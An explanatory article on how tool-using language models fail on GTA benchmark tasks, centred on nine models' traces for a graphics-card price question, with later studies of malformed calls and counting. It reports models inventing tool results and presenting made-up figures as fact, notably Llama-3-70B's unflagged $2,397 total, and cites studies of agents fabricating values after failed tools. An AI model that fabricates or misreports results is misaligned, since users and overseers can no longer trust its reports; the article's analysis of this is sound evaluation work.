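# How tool-using language models fail on tasks that combine image counting, web search and arithmetic

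## Background: language models that call tools, and a benchmark that tests them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces the words that are likely to follow. On its own, it cannot open a web page, and its knowledge is limited to its training data. Developers work around these limits by connecting the model to software tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that counts the objects in a photograph. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and then either calling a tool again or giving an answer.

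Some everyday questions require several tools. Suppose somebody photographs a few bottles of a soft drink and wants to know how much sugar they contain in total. Answering requires counting the bottles in the photo, looking up the sugar content of one bottle on the web, and multiplying the two numbers. A person with a phone could do this in a minute or two, but an agent can fail at any step. It can write a tool call that the software cannot run, count the wrong objects, use an outdated figure, multiply the wrong numbers, or answer before it has the numbers it needs.

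To study such failures, researchers need tasks with known answers and a record of what the agent did. In 2024, Wang, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *GTA* (General Tool Agents), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that has both. The soft drink question is one of the examples its makers gave to the people who wrote the tasks.

### The agent loop

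The model itself only ever produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, does the rest. One run goes as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the user's question together with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the inputs it takes.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and gives a value for each input. Programmers call these values arguments.
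3. The harness reads the call, runs the tool and appends the tool result to the model's context, meaning all the text that the model has in front of it.
4. The model reads the longer context and writes either another tool call or a final answer.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model answers or the harness reaches a limit. GTA's limit is ten turns, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GTA*, a directory page that reproduces the benchmark's setup guide.

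In the soft drink task, the user tells the agent to assume 500 grams of drink per bottle and to take the sugar content from the United States Department of Agriculture. The question does not name the drink, so the agent can sensibly start by calling a tool that describes the picture. Once the description identifies the drink as cola, the agent can search for cola's sugar content and use another tool to count the bottles, in either order. The calculation needs both results. With *n* bottles and *s* grams of sugar per 100 grams of drink, the total is *n* × 5 × *s* grams, and the reference answer is 135 grams. A task's tool chain is the ordered series of calls that solves it. A trace is the full record of one attempt, with every call, every tool result and the final answer.

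A model reaches the outside world only through the harness, so the harness's design affects how well an agent does. Newer benchmarks therefore hold the harness fixed, so that it can't be the reason two models behave differently. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes one such benchmark, with 191 long tasks. All models use the same client program, with its own tools switched off, and every file access, computation or retrieval has to go through a single service with 27 tools. The benchmark also logs the status of each call.

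### ReAct and function calling

The harness must distinguish tool calls from the rest of the model's text. GTA uses a format that comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At the time, models often wrote out their reasoning before answering. This helped, but the reasoning relied only on the model's internal knowledge, so an early factual error could carry through to the end. Other systems had models act in an environment with little explicit reasoning. In ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), the model alternates between the two.

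At step $t$, an agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation from the environment and each $a$ is an earlier action. It chooses its next action from a set $A$. Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An element of $L$, called a thought, is added to the context for the next step, but it changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. A thought might split a question into parts, extract a number from a search result, or propose new search terms after a failed search.

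In their experiments with Wikipedia, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions. One fetched the first five sentences of a page, another found the next sentence on that page containing a given string, and the third, "finish", submitted the answer. The model chooses to finish just as it chooses the other actions, and nothing outside the model checks first whether it has gathered enough evidence.

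GTA's version of the prompt spells out the format in instructions and has five labelled fields:

- *Thought*: what the model needs to solve, and whether a tool would help.
- *Action*: the name of one tool from the list.
- *Action Input*: the arguments, in JSON, a notation that pairs the name of each input with its value.
- *Response*: the tool result, which ReAct calls the observation. Supplying this field is the harness's job.
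- *Final Answer*: what the model writes in place of an action once it is done.

All of this is plain text, so the harness has to find the labels and extract the call from the model's output. The newer alternative is native function calling, which OpenAI added to its programming interface in 2023 and other companies adopted. Developers train the model to produce calls in a fixed structure, and the interface passes each call to the harness as separate data, with fields for the function's name and arguments. This removes most of the guesswork about where a call begins and ends, but the arguments may still not make sense.

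GTA mixes the two styles, which can confuse readers of its traces. The models in the original tests wrote ReAct text, but the benchmark stores both reference solutions and traces in a structure that looks like function calling.

### Three tools: counting, searching, calculating

CountGivenObject takes an image and a short text label for the object to count, and returns only a whole number. If the label was badly chosen, an agent can't tell from the number alone that the count is wrong. DetectGivenObject, another tool in GTA, returns the position of each object it finds along with a score, so an agent could compare the detections with other information about the picture.

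GoogleSearch takes a query and the number of results wanted, and returns text. In the published code of AgentLego, the open-source library that supplies GTA's tools, this text is a numbered list. It starts with Google's own short answer and its summary entry on the subject, if there are any, followed by the title and a snippet of each ordinary result. The tool cuts the list off after 1,500 characters, leaves out web addresses by default, and does not open the pages. An agent whose question names a particular source, as the soft drink question does, may therefore have to guess from a title where a figure comes from. AgentLego's *GoogleSearch* documentation describes the number of results as a setting with a default of ten, but in GTA the caller passes it as an argument.

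Calculator evaluates an expression with a Python interpreter and returns the result. The expression may contain only numbers and operation symbols, so it can't include currency signs, units or words. Solving equations with unknowns requires a different tool.

### What GTA contains

GTA has 229 tasks, 252 images and 14 tools. Besides the three above, there are tools that read text in an image, describe a picture, plot a chart or generate an image. Each task comes with one or two images, such as photographs, screenshots, tables or handwritten notes. The tools actually run, whereas some earlier benchmarks only simulated tools in text. A solution takes two to eight steps, and *ReGRPO* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, puts the typical number at two to four.

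People wrote all of GTA's questions, and they had to avoid giving away the solution. Wang and colleagues had noticed that questions in other benchmarks, often written by a language model, tended to list the steps, such as making an illustration, identifying the objects in it and then adding labels. GTA's instructions rule out even "Please detect the orange", because the wording reveals that the detection tool is needed. The agent has to work out which tools to use and in what order.

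Experts designed 15 examples, and annotators were to write ten new questions from each: six that used the same tools in different situations, two that swapped one tool for another, and two that added or removed tools. For search questions, the answer had to be one that a model was unlikely to produce without searching. It also had to stay the same over time, so the annotators tied it to a year, an organisation or a website. For example, they could ask for a university's place in the 2023 edition of a ranking, but not for its place in the ranking without an edition. For these questions, they also had to save the page's address and a screenshot that showed the answer.

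Three annotators with a background in computer science then solved the tasks by calling the tools themselves, and dropped a question if a tool misread its picture. Their record is the reference tool chain, a series of steps $s_i = (t_i, a_i, r_i)$, where $t_i$ is the tool, $a_i$ its arguments and $r_i$ the value it returned. GPT-4 drafted a chain for each question, which the annotators used as a guide to the format.

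In one of the published chains, the user shows a box of eggs and a recipe, and asks how many boxes twelve servings will take. The first step is to get a description of each image, because the record refers to images only by file name and the solver has no other way to learn what they show. The next steps use one tool to read the recipe, which needs one egg per serving, and CountGivenObject to count the eggs. The count is 6, so the answer is two boxes. But the earlier description of the same photograph mentioned "a dozen eggs". The count is right (the picture's web address includes the words "box of 6"), and an agent that relied on the description would have answered one box. Tool results can therefore contradict each other even in a reference solution, and the solver has to choose between them.

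Wang and colleagues released the paper in July 2024 and revised it that November. The revised version reports 557 tool calls in the reference chains, about 2.4 per task, compared with 728 in the first version. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced a sequel, *GTA-2*, with longer, open-ended assignments, and renamed the original set GTA-Atomic. The tasks remain in use under that name. For instance, *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) runs all 229 with a ReAct agent and the official harness.

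### Two test modes and five measures

GTA tests a model in two modes. In step-by-step mode, the model receives the question and the first *n* steps of the reference chain, and has to predict step *n* + 1. No tools run, and each prediction starts from the correct history, so a mistake cannot affect later steps. In end-to-end mode, the model receives only the question and the tools. It makes its own tool calls and must continue from the results, including bad ones.

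Four of the five main measures belong to the first mode and one to the second.

| Measure | Mode | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| InstAcc | step-by-step | share of steps that the model carries out without an error |
| ToolAcc | step-by-step | how often the model picks the right tool |
| ArgAcc | step-by-step | how often the model gets the arguments right |
| SummAcc | step-by-step | how accurately the model states the final answer when it has all the earlier steps |
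| AnsAcc | end-to-end | how often the model's own run ends in the right answer |

No tool runs in step-by-step mode, so "without an error" in the definition of InstAcc presumably means that the harness could read what the model wrote. ArgAcc is less clear. The paper defines it as the accuracy of "argument name prediction", which would mean that a model scores for knowing that the counting tool has an input named "text", whatever value it enters. The setup guide on Ecosyste.ms has "argument prediction accuracy", and Wang and colleagues write that the measure concerns an argument's value as well as its format. The broader reading, which includes the value, seems more likely, but the definitions alone are not enough to confirm it.

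People who quote a GTA result usually mean AnsAcc, or answer accuracy. A program compares the final answer with reference phrases or texts. The score covers the 172 tasks that end in text but not the 57 that end in an image. The revised paper keeps the wording of all five definitions and adds a second version of AnsAcc that includes the image tasks. For end-to-end runs, it also reports how well the tools a model used match the reference set. Other papers sometimes use these terms differently. In *ReGRPO*, for example, ToolAcc measures the validity of tool calls, so its ToolAcc figures are not comparable with GTA's.

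Most GTA tasks (147) involve two tools, while 17 involve one, 50 involve three and 15 involve four. A task that combines counting, searching and calculating is informative because each step is easy on its own, but the last step depends on all the others, so a single error can make the total wrong. The paper's appendix includes one of these three-tool tasks, about the price of some graphics cards, with the traces of nine models.

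## One question about graphics cards, answered by nine models

The photograph in this task shows a group of men. Each of them wants to buy an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4070 SUPER, a graphics card for gaming computers. The user asks how many dollars they will spend in total, based on the price on NVIDIA's official website "in January". Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, and the first version of their paper includes the traces of nine. The revised version replaces these traces with a selection of errors by two models.

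The reference solution is to count the people in the photo, look up the price and multiply. There are three men and the card cost $599, so the answer is 3 × $599 = $1,797.

NVIDIA announced the card on 8 January 2024. Its announcement, *GeForce RTX 40 SUPER Series Graphics Cards Launching This January* (Burnes and Pacelli, 2024), gave a launch date of 17 January and a price "starting at $599". Other manufacturers were to sell their own versions, so $1,797 is the least the men could expect to pay. The question doesn't give the year, and two of the models assumed the wrong one.

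The written reference steps also contain a mistake. One step is to look up the price of "a RTX 4070", an older card without SUPER in its name. According to the hardware news site TechPowerUp (2024), that card also originally cost $599, but its price was due to drop to $549 once the new card went on sale. Someone who followed the steps exactly could therefore have arrived at $1,647. The reference answer uses the price of the right card.

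Three of the nine models come from OpenAI: GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The others are Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), Mistral Large (Mistral), Llama-3-70B (Meta), Qwen-72B (Alibaba), DeepSeek-67B (DeepSeek) and Yi-34B (01.AI). The "B" in a name stands for billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

The models probably had to choose among only a few of the 14 tools. The paper's example of a full prompt lists three, and each task's file has its own list of relevant tools. For this question, that list would be CountGivenObject, GoogleSearch and Calculator, and the solution uses each once. No trace contains a call to any other tool.

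### The two runs that reach $1,797

GPT-4 follows the reference solution:

1. It calls CountGivenObject with the photograph and the object label "men". The tool returns 3.
2. It calls GoogleSearch with the card's name, the words "price January" and an instruction that limits the search to nvidia.com. It asks for one result and gets an extract from the announcement by Burnes and Pacelli, which includes the price of $599.
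3. It calls Calculator with "3 * 599". The tool returns 1797.

GPT-4 then answers that the three men will need to spend $1797 in total. Limiting the search to nvidia.com was a good idea, because the question asks for NVIDIA's own price and the search tool leaves out web addresses by default. Asking for a single result was riskier. If Google had put a less useful page first, GPT-4 would have had nothing to compare it with, though the model could have searched again.

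GPT-4o makes the same count and multiplication, but it searches for the card's price in "January 2023" and does not limit the search to NVIDIA's site. The card did not exist in January 2023. The tool still returns two useful entries, because it includes Google's own short answer in addition to the one result GPT-4o requested.

The short answer is a comparison of two cards from a review:

| Card | Launch date | Launch price | Online price |
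|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 Super | January 2024 | $599 | $600 |
| RTX 4070 Ti | January 2023 | $799 | $740 |

The other entry is NVIDIA's page for this family of cards, which also has the SUPER at $599. GPT-4o uses $599 and answers "$1797".

The only launch price dated January 2023 is $799, for the other card. An agent that matched the date instead of the product name would have calculated 3 × $799 = $2,397, the wrong answer. The trace doesn't show why GPT-4o chose correctly, because the published records omit the thoughts a model writes before a successful call. Still, it shows that a mistaken search query can be harmless if the tool actually runs and its result contains the right fact.

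### GPT-3.5 counts the wrong thing

GPT-3.5 also begins with CountGivenObject, and its call is valid, but the label is "NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4070 SUPER". The tool looks for graphics cards in a picture of men and returns 0. GPT-3.5 then replies that it cannot determine the total cost without a count of the graphics cards in the image.

The tool counted the object named in the call, and 0 is presumably correct. The mistake was to count graphics cards, when the number to buy depends on the number of men. GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the same tool on the same photograph and got 3, so the label alone explains the difference in the count.

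It doesn't explain why the run ended there. GPT-3.5 could have tried again with "men", and it had good reason to, since the tool had counted 0 of something that the question doesn't place in the picture. It could also have searched for the price, which doesn't depend on the count. It did neither, and its reply treats the 0 as a missing result.

### Claude 3 and Llama-3-70B write their own tool results

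Claude 3 starts with suitable arguments for the counting tool: the image and the label "man". At this point it should stop and wait for the result, but it goes on writing. Its text continues with:

- a response that gives the number of men as 6
- a thought that it now needs the price
- a GoogleSearch call for the price in "January 2023", asking for three results
- the beginning of a list of search results, in which NVIDIA has not yet released the card.

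The text breaks off mid-word. The harness tries to parse everything from the counting arguments onwards as the input of one call and rejects it because it isn't valid JSON, so no tool runs. The record lists the tool as GoogleSearch, even though the text starts with arguments for CountGivenObject, so the harness apparently combined the last tool name with the first set of arguments.

The 6 and the search results are invented tool results, meaning text that the model writes itself and then treats as if a tool had returned it. Models can do this when the harness lets them keep writing after a tool call, and the example settings that Wang and colleagues give stop the output only at the end of the model's turn. The 6 is not an ordinary miscount, because the counting tool never examined the photograph.

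Claude 3's final answer is that the six men could not have bought the card because it was not out in January 2023, and that no price is available. The release date claim is true, but the user never mentioned 2023, and the count of six is wrong.

GPT-4o put the same wrong year in its query as Claude 3, but its search ran and returned both the price and the launch date, January 2024. Claude 3 invented its search results, which could only repeat the model's existing assumptions, so nothing in its run could correct the year.

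Llama-3-70B writes a whole solution in one go. It starts with arguments for the counting tool, including a "bbox" (a box's position in an image), which this tool does not take. Then it writes "Let's assume the output is 3", followed by a search for the price and a response that puts the price at around $799. It ends with a calculation of 3 × 799 and a response with the total of $2397. The harness rejects the text as invalid JSON and records it as a call to Calculator, again the last tool in the text.

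Llama-3-70B submits the same text again, then changes only the unnecessary argument, which now contains coordinates. The harness rejects both attempts. After three failed calls, the model answers that the total cost is $2397.

The assumed number of men happens to be right and the multiplication is correct, but the price is $200 too high per card, which makes the total $600 too high. Burnes and Pacelli give $799 as the starting price of a different new card, the RTX 4070 Ti SUPER, and the older RTX 4070 Ti also launched at $799. The model may have confused one of these with the card in the question, but nothing in the trace confirms this.

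Llama-3-70B's answer is probably the worst of the nine for a user. Some of the others are obviously useless, because they contain no total or the model admits that something is missing. Llama-3-70B gives a plausible amount in dollars, and the words "Let's assume" appear only in the rejected calls, which a user would not normally see.

It is unclear why Llama-3-70B stopped after three failed calls. The agent framework may have forced it to answer, or it may have answered without being forced to. GTA runs its agent loop on Lagent, an open-source framework. Lagent's documentation gives a default limit of four turns and includes a prompt for forcing an answer, which tells the model to give its results from the history so far. Three failed calls and an answer would fit that limit, but GTA's setup guide sets the limit at ten, and the trace contains neither the limit nor the prompt.

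### Four runs without a tool call

The remaining four models end their runs without calling any tool.

Mistral Large replies that the cost would be "$XXX per man", and that it can't determine the exact total without knowing the number of men in the picture. It could have got this number from CountGivenObject. It doesn't mention that the price is missing too, and puts a placeholder where the price should be. (The caption describes this reply as the second of two parts, but there is no first part. This is probably a slip, since Wang and colleagues mention Mistral among the models that tend to answer directly.)

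Qwen-72B asks the user for the card's January price on NVIDIA's official website, which it was supposed to look up itself. It would have been reasonable to ask which January the user meant, because the request was unclear on that point. GTA has no simulated user who could reply, so the question ends the run.

DeepSeek-67B gives the cost as $599 per man. That price is correct, but the model doesn't count the men or give a total, so it doesn't answer the question. The model produced the price without a search, and the number could have come from the wrong card, because the older RTX 4070 had the same original price, as TechPowerUp reported.

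Yi-34B writes the word "black", then the markers that separate turns in a chat, a new user question about whether a car is moving left or right, and the first words of the prompt's instruction on how to think. None of this is about graphics cards. It looks like a fragment of another conversation about pictures.

The responses from Mistral Large and Qwen-72B each identify a missing piece of information that one of the available tools could have supplied, but neither model calls a tool to get it. DeepSeek-67B's response doesn't mention any missing information, and Yi-34B's doesn't address the question.

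### Sorting the nine runs

The table shows where each run first departs from the reference solution and the types of failure involved. A premature answer is a final answer that a model gives before it has the tool results it needs.

| Model | First departure | What followed | Final answer | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | count of 3, price of $599, multiplication | $1,797 | none |
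| GPT-4o | searches for the price in January 2023 | the search still returns $599 | $1,797 | wrong date in the search, without effect |
| GPT-3.5 | asks the counting tool for the graphics card | the tool returns 0, and the model makes no more calls | cannot determine the total | wrong object label, premature answer |
| Claude 3 | writes its own count of 6 and its own search results | the harness rejects the call | no price, because the card was not out in January 2023 | malformed call, invented tool results, wrong date |
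| Llama-3-70B | adds an argument that the tool lacks, then writes its own results | the harness rejects three calls | $2,397 | malformed calls, invented tool results, wrong price in the calculation |
| Mistral Large | calls no tool | the run ends | "$XXX per man", no total | premature answer |
| Qwen-72B | calls no tool | the run ends | asks the user for the price | premature answer |
| DeepSeek-67B | calls no tool | the run ends | $599 per man, no total | premature answer, missing multiplication |
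| Yi-34B | writes unrelated text | the run ends | none | output that ignores the task and the format |

Qwen-72B's reply is a question, but the harness treats it as a final answer, so it counts as a premature answer. Several runs fit more than one type, either because one mistake led to another or because the model made two separate mistakes.

The nine traces contain only seven tool results (three counts, two searches and two calculations), all from the OpenAI models. As far as the traces show, all seven were correct. The failures therefore came from what the models requested, what they made up and when they stopped. No model made a multiplication error either, and the wrong total came from a wrong price.

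Wang and colleagues say that models with higher answer accuracy tend to produce longer tool chains, and give GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 as examples. This trace is weak support for the claim about Claude 3, because the harness ran neither of the two calls in its text and the results are invented.

The traces are good evidence of how a run can fail, since they show the exact call or reply where each one went wrong. They don't show how often this happens, because there is only one question and one published run per model, and a model can behave differently on another attempt. Wang and colleagues don't explain why they chose this question or these nine models, so they may have picked a case in which the differences were especially clear.

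The conditions may not have been identical either. The calls by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 contain the image's full path on the laboratory's server, while those by GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-3-70B contain a short path. Somebody may have shortened the paths for publication, or the runs may have used slightly different settings. The counting tool returned 3 with both kinds of path, so the difference probably didn't affect the count.

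Each failure here may not be typical of the model that produced it. GPT-4 has the only faultless run on this question, yet its answer accuracy on the whole benchmark was below 50%. Wang and colleagues later sorted 62 faulty responses by GPT-4 and found that in 24 of them the model had asked the user for more information, much as Qwen-72B does here.

All nine models are also old by now. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues added newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, to the benchmark's leaderboard. These traces don't show how those models would handle the question.

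## Malformed tool calls and invented tool results

In the graphics card task, Claude 3 and Llama-3-70B both tried to use the counting tool. The harness rejected every attempt, and both models then answered with numbers they had made up. Both problems occurred because each model kept writing after its tool call, which made the call unreadable and put false results into the context.

### What the harness needs from a call

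A harness can run a call only if the call names an existing tool, the arguments are valid JSON, and every required argument is there under the right name. A call to the counting tool must use the name CountGivenObject and include two arguments, for example `{"image": "image/image_14.jpg", "text": "men"}`.

GTA uses the Lagent framework to parse tool calls. According to Lagent's documentation, its parser uses the labels of the ReAct format to split the model's reply into a thought, a tool name and the tool's input. Lagent's source code has separate codes for failures such as invalid actions, missing actions and argument errors. Claude 3 and Llama-3-70B both triggered the argument error code.

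A model can recover from a rejected call by correcting it and trying again, but only if it receives an error message that describes the problem. In the records of these two runs, the message "invalid json format" is stored with the model's own call, and the field for the tool's reply is empty, so it is unclear whether the models ever saw the message. If they didn't, that would help explain why Llama-3-70B submitted the same text twice.

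### How a model comes to invent a tool result

A language model continues text, and ReAct transcripts follow a predictable pattern in which a tool's input is followed by a line that starts with "Response:" and then another thought. If nothing interrupts the model after a call, a made-up response is a likely continuation. GTA's prompt may encourage this, since it gives the format of the "Response:" line without explaining that the harness will write it.

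In Claude 3's run, the model wrote valid arguments for the counting tool, but nothing stopped the output there. It went on to invent a count of 6 and other text, and the harness rejected everything as one unreadable call. But the rejected text stayed in the run's log, which Lagent uses to build each new prompt. The model could therefore read its own count of 6, and its final answer referred to "the 6 men".

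The number 6 has no other source in the run, which is good evidence that the invented count carried over into the answer. Llama-3-70B's final answer of $2,397 also matches the total in its rejected text, although the model may have produced the same number again independently.

If the harness had discarded everything from "Response:" onwards, Claude 3's call would have been usable. Llama-3-70B's call might still have failed, because it contained an argument that the counting tool doesn't accept.

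*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often models report tool results without running any tool. It tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and several small open models, with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. The share of runs with such reports ranged from 0 to 42.5% across models. These figures are lower bounds because Gurram detected the reports with fixed rules, which can miss some.

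Gurram attributes most of these cases to the harness, which lets the model write a tool call and a final answer in a single response. Its parser gives priority to the final answer, so the run ends before the tool is called and the user receives whatever the model wrote. The rates therefore describe the model and harness together, and the same models could do much better in a different setup. Most of these models are also old by now.

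### What GTA's error counts show

Wang and colleagues sorted the failed tool calls of all 16 models in 2024. A format error means that the model didn't follow the format for a call, and an argument format error means that it got the format of the arguments wrong. The remaining errors were mainly internal errors in the tools. These are the figures for the nine models whose traces they published:

| Model | Argument format error (%) | Format error (%) | Other (%) |
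|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.35 | 70.29 | 25.36 |
| GPT-4o | 19.13 | 78.69 | 13.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.32 | 8.10 | 20.24 |
| Claude 3 | 82.86 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Mistral Large | 72.07 | 4.47 | 3.07 |
| Llama-3-70B | 69.70 | 29.51 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-72B | 71.43 | 10.71 | 17.86 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 34.39 | 58.22 | 7.39 |
| Yi-34B | 6.22 | 88.11 | 5.67 |

The percentages are shares of a model's errors, not of its calls. Most of GPT-4's errors were format errors, for example, but it had the highest rate of successful calls. The rows for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and Mistral Large don't add up to 100% (Mistral Large's adds up to about 80%), and the paper doesn't explain why.

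Wang and colleagues conclude that Claude 3 follows the format for calls well but can't pass arguments in the correct format. The graphics card trace suggests another explanation for at least some of these errors. Claude 3's arguments there were correct, and the harness rejected them only because of the text that followed. One trace can't show how often this happened, but if it was common, the 82.86% would partly measure a failure to stop writing, which a small change to the harness could have prevented.

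### Why arguments matter so much for the answer

Wang and colleagues also found that, of the four step-by-step measures, ArgAcc, the measure for arguments, had the highest correlation with answer accuracy across the 16 models. The text of the paper doesn't give the coefficients, but calculating them from its results table gives about 0.98 for ArgAcc, 0.90 for ToolAcc, 0.87 for InstAcc and 0.66 for SummAcc.

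They call this a "buckets effect", after the idea that a bucket holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. A task needs several correct steps in a row, so a model that is bad at one of them will usually fail, however good it is at the others. For example, if a task has three steps that succeed independently 95%, 95% and 40% of the time, the whole task succeeds 36% of the time. Making the first two steps perfect would raise this only to 40%, while doubling the success rate of the weakest step would raise it to 72%.

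Most models in 2024 were weakest at supplying arguments to tools. Llama-3-70B had lower argument accuracy than the smaller Qwen1.5-14B (4.31% against 6.28%) and lower answer accuracy (8.32% against 12.42%), although it scored higher on the other three measures.

The 0.98 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far ahead of the other models on both measures, and two such points can produce a high coefficient almost by themselves. Eight of the 16 models had an ArgAcc below 0.4%, yet their answer accuracy ranged from 0.58% to 10.56%. If argument accuracy strictly limited answer accuracy, all eight should have scored close to zero on both. They may have guessed some answers or used arguments that worked but didn't match the reference.

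### Preventing malformed calls

The simplest remedy is a stop sequence, a piece of text that ends the model's output as soon as the model writes it. With "Response:" as a stop sequence, Claude 3 would have stopped right after its arguments, and the counting tool could have run. A stop sequence doesn't help if the model invents a result without first writing "Response:", or if it answers without calling the tool.

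Native function calling separates the two roles more clearly. The model's turn ends with the call, and the result comes back in a separate message that only the harness writes.

Developers can also constrain the output to a schema, a formal description of the arguments a tool accepts. A model writes in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software rules out tokens that would break the schema and chooses from the rest. The model therefore cannot leave out a bracket, invent an argument name or write a word where the schema requires a number.

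None of these methods checks whether a value makes sense. GPT-3.5's request to count graphics cards in a picture of men would pass all of them, because the tool accepts any text as a label.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a more serious case from a system for analysing factory data. An agent based on Qwen3-32B looked up quality problems at a station called "BOND-1", but the factory had no such station. The database correctly returned no rows. The agent took this to mean there had been no failures and reported that quality at the station was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers it used.

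A schema could prevent this error by listing every station in the factory, but nobody can list every sensible search query in advance.

To measure the effect of one wrong value, Gurram replaced one argument in a model's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London or a date shifted by 180 days. The model then received the result of the altered call and continued. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without the replacement, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered run had no rejected calls, the increase was twice as large, at 44.7 percentage points. The models could have noticed that the result was for the wrong city and searched again, but they often didn't.

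### Invented values after a valid call

A model can also invent a result after the tool has run. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance. The model had to call the right tool, but the tool never returned a usable value, so the correct response was to report the failure.

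The model was dishonest in 14.1% of 688 cases. In all but one of these, it presented a value that it had either invented or copied from the unusable result. In the other, it declined to answer but gave a false reason.

The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported an error:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Error status (server error or timeout) | 0.0 |
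| Status "ok", answer cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| Status "ok", no data | 8.1 |
| Status "ok", required field missing | 14.0 |
| Status "ok", outdated or unavailable value | 18.6 |
| Status "ok", corrupted value | 23.3 |
| Status "ok", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3 |

A search tool usually reports success even if none of its results contains the right price. A counting tool also reports success when it returns 0 for a badly chosen label.

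The zero in the first row can be consistent with the behaviour of Claude 3 and Llama-3-70B, whose calls did produce errors. Those two models had already written their numbers before the calls failed, and they may not have received the error messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also newer.

Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. They think this works because it gives the model an explicit alternative to providing a value. They also checked the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of these, CrewAI, the rate was 24.67%, though the test procedure was somewhat different.

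A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the responses. It agreed well with human labels, but the comparison covered only 30 responses.

### Where the errors are in 2026

Newer models write valid calls more reliably. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 100 office and customer service tasks that involve documents, images, audio and video. The benchmark has 324 tools, and a task counts as solved only if the result passes every check. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved 41% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 32%, while humans solved 94%.

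The researchers sorted the failures by hand. Stronger models made fewer schema mistakes, and their remaining errors were mostly in understanding images and other media and in checking the finished work. Weaker models had both kinds of problem. The paper charts the error counts but doesn't give rates in the text, so the size of the shift is hard to tell.

Liu and colleagues also write that wrong tool calls and wrong parameters are still the most widespread errors overall. This is compatible with the first finding, because these categories include much more than malformed calls. For example, an agent that edits the wrong worksheet or does not search for a current fact makes such an error even if all its calls are valid.

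One of their examples closely resembles the tasks in GTA. A user uploads a hand-drawn floor plan for a wedding and asks for a budget for the tables and chairs, excluding one cancelled table. Gemini 3 Pro opened the picture, created the spreadsheet and entered working formulas, but it counted 28 chairs instead of 27. At $5 per chair, the total was $5 too high, and the task failed.

In the image and slide editing tasks, agents often stopped without looking at the result. Some checked only that the file existed or had the right dimensions, which can't reveal overlapping text.

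*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) provides numbers for different kinds of argument errors. The system uses Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to write test scenarios for seven sets of tools, including the calls an agent should make. A second model grades these written calls, so the system doesn't test agents at work. The output had to follow a schema.

The choice of tools was perfect in 77% of the graded records, but the arguments were perfect in only 42%. Wrong argument values were the main problem in 223 records, wrong types in 31 and wrong names in 11. Wrong values were also by far the most common argument error in the grades from another company's model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

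The schema probably explains part of this gap. When an output didn't fit the schema, the system retried up to three times and then discarded it, so some malformed outputs never reached the grader. The result still shows which errors remain after software filters out malformed outputs.

Tools with many optional inputs caused the most trouble. The tools for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, had 11.2 inputs on average and the lowest scores for arguments. One input, "ref", appears in seven of them with different meanings. The only invented tool names were also for Git, in 3 of 893 calls. All three were real Git commands missing from this set of tools, so the model had probably learned them in training.

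## The counting step: naming the object and counting it

To get a correct count, the agent first has to choose a label that fits the question, which means working out who is buying something or what a price applies to. The counting tool then has to find everything in the picture that the label describes and nothing else. A more accurate tool can't correct errors caused by a bad label.

The two tasks also suit different software. According to *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2026), detectors (programs that locate objects in images) are good at finding positions but weak at understanding language. Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The difference comes partly from training. If a model places the edge of an apple at pixel 34 instead of 32, a detector's training penalises the error only slightly, because it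 treats positions as quantities. A multimodal model writes positions as tokens, so its training treats "34" as a wrong token and gives no credit for being close.

### How a text-prompted counter works

A text-prompted counter takes an image and a phrase. Many such counters are built around a detector and work roughly like this:

1. The software turns the phrase and the regions of the image into lists of numbers. Training has made these lists similar when a region shows what the phrase describes.
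2. It proposes candidate boxes and gives each a score for how well its content matches the phrase.
3. It removes duplicates. If two boxes overlap heavily, they probably surround the same object, so the software keeps only the one with the higher score.
4. It discards the boxes whose score is below a threshold and counts the rest.

The count is the number of scores with $s_i > \tau$, where $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ are the scores that remain after step 3 and $\tau$ is the threshold. In a photograph of three men, two might face the camera and score 0.8 and 0.7, while the third stands half behind a door and scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 gives a count of 2. A threshold of 0.3 gives 3, but the software might then also count a coat on a hook. Removing duplicates involves a similar trade-off, because the boxes around two people standing close together can overlap so much that the software drops one.

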